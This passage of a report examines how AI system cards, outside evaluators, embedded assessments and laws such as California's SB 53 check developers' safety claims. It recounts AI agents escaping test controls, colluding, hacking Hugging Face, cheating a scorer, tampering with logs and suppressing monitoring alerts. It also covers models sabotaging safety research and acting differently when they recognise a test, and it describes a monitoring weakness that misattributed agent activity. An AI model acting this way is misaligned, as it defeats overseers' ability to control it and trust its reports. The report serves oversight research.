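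When it launched the models, Anthropic announced that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Simula's reviewers pointed to results further inside the card. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than earlier models to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. The model and its safeguards were also less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads, and the model handled conversations about self-harm less well. The reviewers thought Anthropic had reported these regressions quietly under a reassuring headline, and they called this the clearest sign that it had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

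Both descriptions could be accurate, because an overall rate of misbehaviour can stay level while one kind gets worse and another improves. "Seven times more likely" is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which Simula's summary does not give. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. Even so, the reviewers have the stronger argument about emphasis. Interference with safety research matters more than most other failings because it undermines the tests on which the reassuring average depends.

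They also complained that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that it does not offer to the public. They further objected that Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. This is serious for outside testers, who could mistake the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability.

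Anthropic has since revised the Fable 5 card, and one change seems to concern that safeguard. Requests about developing frontier AI models now trigger a switch to an Opus model, and Anthropic reworded the card to make clear that this safeguard no longer differs in kind from the others. The revision may not have been a response to Simula, but it meets part of the objection.

Simula's reviewers found regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's. They credited Anthropic with giving more information than its rivals about comparisons between models and about contamination, the accidental inclusion of test material in the training data, but faulted it for no longer disclosing some details about contamination that it used to give.

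Most readers learned of the AI Security Institute's result through a card that Anthropic wrote, a common arrangement that has its own risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. The next day, the company publicly corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. The correction was possible only because Eleos had its own report to compare with the card.

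### When the model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model with evaluation awareness can recognise that it is being tested, and may then act differently. Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported such behaviour in its own testing and acknowledged that it can lower confidence that an evaluation reflects what the model does outside the test.

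A model's ability to recognise tests affects its score. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of office tasks when it thinks the task is real and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will see it cheat 5% of the time. If the next model cheats as often on real tasks but recognises 80% of tests, testers will see it cheat 2% of the time. The developer can truthfully write in the system card that observed cheating has fallen by more than half, but users will notice no improvement.

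If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, comparisons between old and new models become less reliable, because a more capable model is likely to be better at recognising tests. Risk ratings increasingly rest on these comparisons. Adding questions or narrowing the confidence intervals doesn't help, because the test still measures the wrong quantity. A developer could usefully report how often the model seemed to recognise the test and how it behaved in the runs where it did not, though this would miss any recognition that doesn't show in what the model writes.

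Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. When METR tried in 2026 to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the answer depended on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, pointed out that there were no clear rules on what counts as cheating, and that the question is even harder to settle if the model knows it is being tested and thinks cheating is part of the exercise. METR published its figures with a warning that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

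## How outsiders check what a developer reports

METR could warn readers about its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had run the tests itself. Most people who want to check a system card have much less to go on, and many have only the card. Some test the model after release, a few get access shortly before, and since 2026 a handful have worked inside the companies. Checkers with more access can see more, but the developer usually wants more say over what they publish.

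### Reading the published claims

Anyone can judge whether a card contains enough information to check its claims. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning did this systematically. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

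The share of well-supported claims was 38.1%, and resampling the claims gave a range of 33.5% to 42.8%, so the result doesn't depend on a few odd cases. But the sample includes reports from Stanford as well as developers' own cards, so the figure doesn't describe developers alone.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury set a harder test by asking whether an outsider could validate a claim using only the information released with it. The study scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers on six fields that affect whether someone could reproduce them. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. Most failures came from ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, or lack of access to what the testers had used. Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept, and with so few claims, chance could shift the 21% figure by about ten points either way.

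A system card can support a claim well without giving outsiders enough information to check it. Suppose a card claims that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, explains how the testers collected the requests, and gives a table of results by topic. A reader might reasonably call that well supported. But if the requests are private and the card omits who decided what counted as a refusal, nobody outside can repeat the test. The policymakers' guide to Evaluation Cards therefore advises people to treat a company's safety score as a claim, not an audited fact.

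People who work only from public documents can publish everything they find, as Simula's reviewers did when they criticised Anthropic's card for Mythos 5. The reviewers could show that a finding was in the wrong place or lacked support, but they could not show that a number was wrong.

### Testing a model that is already on sale

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can run new tests and publish the results without asking anyone, as SecureBio did when it retested o1 and o3 on virology. But they have only a customer's access, so they can't see the training data or the company's internal monitoring. They also can't test a version of the model without safeguards, so the safeguards may hide some of what it can do.

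OpenAI and Anthropic partly removed that last obstacle for each other in the summer of 2025. Each ran safety tests on the other's released models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and published its findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It reported that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worried it more because they were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model from either company except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too easily.

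OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. In a test of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which limited false statements but also made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong.

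A company is more believable when it publishes a result in which its rival does better than when it praises itself. But each company chose its own tests, so the results cannot be combined into a ranking. Each also knew that the other was about to publish something about its models. Neither company examined how the other trained its models or monitored them in use.

### Testing before release

Developers often give selected outsiders early access to a model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Pattern Labs as outside testers. For o3, they received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and the launch candidates. OpenAI reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides which findings appear. Government institutes also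 test restricted models, as the UK's did with Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI argues that outside assessors protect it against confirmation bias, and it has published an account of the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for them. The time it gives them matters as much as those terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) looked at SecureBio's disclosure about its test of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, and SecureBio cut down its plans to fit, but then got four. SecureBio made the disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the conditions evaluators need, which says an independent evaluation often takes at least 20 business days.

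Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Tests usually show only the minimum a model can do, so a short test that finds nothing alarming is weak evidence that the model is safe.

OpenAI advises readers of outside reports to look for the claim a test was designed to examine, and evaluators with four days have time to check very few claims.

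### Reading the confidential version

An evaluator can also check the company's reasoning. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging the company's own work. According to METR (2025), a review of one such report, Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR also saw existing internal material, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. It concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Anthropic and METR each revised their documents several times during the process, which probably improved them, but the public saw only the final versions and can't tell which mistakes METR caught.

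For the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again had the unredacted text and judged the redactions on four criteria. But this kind of check does not cover everything a company leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) discusses a document that relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and summarised the results. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in it, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have withheld the underlying evidence. A blacked-out line shows readers that something is missing, but they may not notice evidence left out of a summary.

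### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with secure access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. An audit would cover the whole company, because a model that is never released can still do damage if staff use it carelessly or somebody steals it, and tests of the released product would not reveal either problem.

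They also observe that "audited" can mean very different things, so they propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which leans on information from the company and speaks mainly to the properties of particular systems | Yes; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
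| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its internal AI agents do. An auditor at a low level might read a description of the monitoring system and test a copy of it. At a higher level, the auditor might inspect the real system and question the people who run it. At the top level, the auditor would need to be able to tell whether the company had prepared a cleaned-up set of records for the visit. A hospital that sees "independently audited" in a sales brochure would need to know the level of the audit to judge how far to trust the claim.

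Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, for instance after the company changes the model. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry. Another body would audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and everyone else a summary or redacted version.

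Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. All three organisations carry out assessments of this kind. These contributors know the practical problems well, but they would also gain from more audits. The people the paper describes as most affected by AI, and least able to scrutinise or contest it, would still depend on a summary written by others.

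### Working inside the company

Embedded assessment would take outside evaluators some way up those levels. The evaluators get access comparable to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices, and can look at live systems, read internal documents and talk to staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues made the case for it in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), noting that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

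In March 2026, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One weakness the employee found involved a single setting on the machine where an agent runs. Changing it made the system attribute the agent's activity to the wrong source, which made people much less likely to check that activity. METR thought this weakness would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model from outside would not have revealed it, because the fault was not in the model.

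METR (2026) found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 but concluded that none severely undermined its main claims, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Anthropic received the full 26 pages of findings, some METR staff received a redacted version, and the public received a much shorter account. Outsiders therefore have to accept METR's judgement that the weaknesses did not matter much, although METR is in a far better position to judge.

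Charnock and colleagues want outside checks to become continuous. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months and say whether any redactions were material to their conclusions. The company would name a senior employee to be accountable for its response. Serious problems the company left unresolved would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to government if nothing else worked.

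However, the paper mentions clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published, as one way to reassure nervous companies. This fits badly with the rest of the proposal, because a developer would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad. If nobody announced the withdrawal, the public would never know that there had been findings. Requiring developers to announce withdrawals would solve part of the problem.

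### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI allowed an embedded outside investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR and Redwood published theirs, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

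The reports agree on the outline. During OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking skills, the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through an unauthorised channel and broke into another company's systems. An internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible.

The public learned much about the scale of the incident from the joint report. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Before the report, people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

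Unlike the outside investigators, OpenAI concentrated on explaining why its safeguards had failed and how it would prevent a recurrence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasised that the models had been running with reduced safeguards. Its report, as CyberScoop quoted it, claimed that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold with the set-up and instructions used in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI also found evidence that its training may inadvertently have played a part.

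The outside investigators focused mainly on what the agents were trying to achieve. In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole hacking test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with its logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the motive for the attack was to understand how the scoring program worked.

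Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different remedies. If reduced safeguards were the main problem, OpenAI could largely solve it by strengthening them in tests. If training had produced models that would cooperate for days to beat a scorer, the next, more capable model might try the same thing against better safeguards. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Even if OpenAI's report and the joint report gave all the same facts about July, readers could still reject that view.

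The agreement on facts is also weaker evidence because METR and Redwood worked from data that OpenAI supplied instead of collecting their own. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that their assessment would inform its own report. OpenAI also chose the period, 7 to 13 July, so the figures of 1,200 and 700 describe only that week and don't cover the warning signs in the Axios headline, which came weeks earlier.

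The investigators, Charnock and colleagues, report that they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* puts the number of agent transcripts under review at about 1,300. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Checking OpenAI's 100-fold claim would require running the models under both set-ups, which the investigators could not do.

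According to The Decoder, METR later said a fuller investigation would examine whether the agents deceived people and might have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and that narrower investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI are best understood as one of these narrower investigations.

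### What became of the pledges by December 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". Later that month six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord in which they made a looser promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedding evaluators.

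Anthropic has carried out the main part of its pledge. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. The terms vary a good deal, as shown by Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the Apollo terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

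| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Broadly what Anthropic's risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
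| Redactions the company can seek | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No prior approval needed | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about internal-only models |

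Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to deter employees with something awkward to report.

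OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners. He thought the pilot might well satisfy the White House accord but clearly fell short of Altman's promise, and he was right about the promise. By the end of November OpenAI had signed agreements for a useful set of narrow assessments, with a fuller one by Transluce planned for early 2027, but it had not provided employee-like access.

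Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticized Anthropic's arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He said they would receive as many documents as an employee while trying to design their own tests, and would spend much of their time keeping up. Anthropic had compared the researchers to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of practice behind them. He still preferred having the six researchers to having none.

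### Who pays, who publishes and who can object

METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but NPR reports that METR has disclosed a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which is that it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he thinks only a legal requirement would change that.

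Accenture's independence is harder to judge. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators not to hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet them, since it is a huge firm with many other clients. But a favourable evaluation would make it easier for Accenture to sell Claude to those clients, and the criteria, at least as Anthropic summarises them, don't seem to cover that incentive.

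OpenAI's work with Goodfire raises a similar doubt. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

At a workshop in July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office presented a proposed system for rating evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should be free from the managerial, financial or operational influence of the company whose model they assess. The experts were broadly positive but raised concerns and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The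 AI Office says its views may change. METR would probably score highly if the rating were based on fees and shareholdings alone, even though it names access as a source of pressure.

Control over publication varies even within one company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. The permission requirement can make a count of published results misleading. If a company commissioned ten small reviews and allowed only the eight favourable ones to appear, the public would see no unfavourable results.

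Evaluators who can't publish everything have negotiated the right to object. METR can describe the nature of Anthropic's redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, without revealing the redacted content. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce will list the access it requested from OpenAI and OpenAI's responses. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full unredacted findings. These rights give companies more reason not to hide things. Readers can learn that evidence is missing and that a competent person thinks it matters, but they still can't see the evidence and judge for themselves.

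### The case for confidentiality

Developers keep test questions private because they worry about attackers and competitors. The same worries apply to much of what an embedded evaluator sees, such as details of training and computing power. Anthropic's approach is to give this information to a few evaluators who publish their conclusions, which is meant to make the company accountable without making everything public. Brundage and colleagues largely agree, since they think many of the details should stay confidential and most readers would need an expert to interpret them anyway.

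Giving evaluators access creates risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote evaluators need credentials, which a thief might use to copy the model or remove its safety controls. On-site evaluators avoid much of this danger, but they overhear things, and some later work with competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic keeps details of its model architecture from METR for this reason, though it says it will generally try to share them after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods like the one-year restriction on certain senior bank examiners in the United States, which could make evaluators less of a risk than employees who are free to join a rival immediately.

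Companies also worry that a court might order an evaluator's notes to be handed over, as an American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, only developers that agree to them take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think developers will mostly have to accept it, since the purpose of an assessment is to find out whether something is wrong.

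These arguments justify withholding a recipe, a password or a description of how a company trains its models, but they do much less to justify withholding a result. Transluce could report how often a model deceived its testers without revealing anything about how OpenAI built it, yet it has agreed to publish nothing about internal-only models, at least one of which it will study. The model that did most to cause the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish findings about it only after the attack had become public. If Transluce finds similar behaviour in an internal-only model, OpenAI's oversight committee will learn of it, but the pilot's public report will leave it out.

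## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

California requires large developers to report to the state, but not to the public, on the risks of models they use internally, even if they never release them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it has given the state, such a developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and nobody can obtain the summaries through a public records request. European Union law also requires developers to tell the regulator more than they tell the public. In both places the system card is now partly a legal document, and it is usually the only one of the required documents that outsiders can read.

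### How voluntary documents became legal ones

The leading developers had published safety frameworks, including their thresholds, before any law required it. The California Legislature described this as an industry best practice in *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), but found that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The idea behind SB 53 came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which an expert working group recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after objections from the technology industry. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), that bill originally had a section on third-party audits, which SB 53 lacks. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, thinks audits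 could return under the next governor. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it sets its thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses the thresholds itself, but the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes.

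This is how the main laws divided the information in December 2026:

| | In force? | The public gets | The regulator gets | Companies building on the model get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | The framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Only what the public gets |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The framework | Incident reports | Only what the public gets |
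| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | A summary of training data and, where needed, summaries of the framework and model report | The full framework and model report, incident reports, and technical documents on request | Documents on what the model can and can't do |

### What SB 53 demands of a system card

A large developer that releases a new model in California must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

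The legal minimum is low. The developer doesn't have to disclose how many questions a test had, how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, or how a competent person would have scored. The California Legislature encourages companies to match industry best practice but does not require it. A card could meet very few of the 28 criteria in STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and still comply. If no outsider tested the model, the company can comply by saying so.

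The disclosures SB 53 requires are also narrow in subject. They concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. If a model that reads medical scans missed tumours more often in one ethnic group, and thousands of patients got treatment too late over several years, that harm would fall outside the definition and SB 53 would not require the developer to mention it. The definition leaves out most of what Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to show.

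SB 53 lets a company redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But as with the risk report that METR reviewed, a redaction rule doesn't cover evidence that a company leaves out of a summary.

The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" determines what developers must report to the state. They have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially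 higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face did not clearly qualify. Nobody seems to have been physically hurt. OpenAI's agents got around controls during a test, but lawyers could argue about whether that test was "designed to elicit" the behaviour and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI evidently saw a gap in the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August 2026 the company asked the state to require monitoring of models in training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had earlier been among the companies with concerns about SB 53.

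Anyone can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. From 2027 the office will also publish an annual summary of incidents that combines the details and omits company names. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents can take concerns to the attorney general, and a developer can't forbid this by contract or punish them for it. This protection probably would not extend to embedded evaluators from METR or Apollo, because they are not the developer's employees.

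### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) covers both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

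OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. OpenAI concluded that it did not have to add the safeguards because its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

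The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the new model lacked autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The Midas Project's second point seems the stronger. OpenAI has admitted that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies, which test something related that is easier to measure. Under OpenAI's reading, a model with dangerous hacking skills gets the extra safeguards only if it also scores highly on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI can't yet measure well. A company may choose such a rule, but it needs to do so openly. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new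 version and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI explains its framework in the system card for the model in dispute, a reader can't easily tell whether it is interpreting the framework or amending it.

SB 53 also excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith. This exception does not extend to a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which the law penalizes separately. A company that misreads its framework in good faith could therefore still breach it, though a court would first have to decide what the framework meant.

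No court has done so. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, and the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the duty covers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

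### California sues under older laws

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but neither of its two claims seeks penalties under SB 53.

In August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Fifteen states took part, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

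The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. These allegations resemble those SB 53 was written to address, but the state brought them under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

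One likely reason is that the older laws offer more remedies. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the older laws let him seek court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The state also argues that testing unsafe models does more potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users than it is worth to society, a judgement that courts don't have to make under SB 53.

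Part of the case against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. The complaint says the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK rightly warns against reading this figure as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cited an OpenAI report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Publishing such information gives a company's opponents evidence, which creates an incentive to keep quiet. SB 53's reporting duties offer some protection against that incentive, but only for the information they cover.

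OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The state's complaint is about OpenAI's response to its subpoenas. It says OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish a lot about one attack and still withhold information about others. No court has ruled on the allegations.

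National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private groups can't sue for a breach of SB 53's disclosure rules. Four advocacy groups therefore also relied on the Unfair Competition Law when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups want to halt further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with the other three groups, quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including one in Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

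### Who does the verifying?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It starts from a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, while people may come to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies know most about the technology, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

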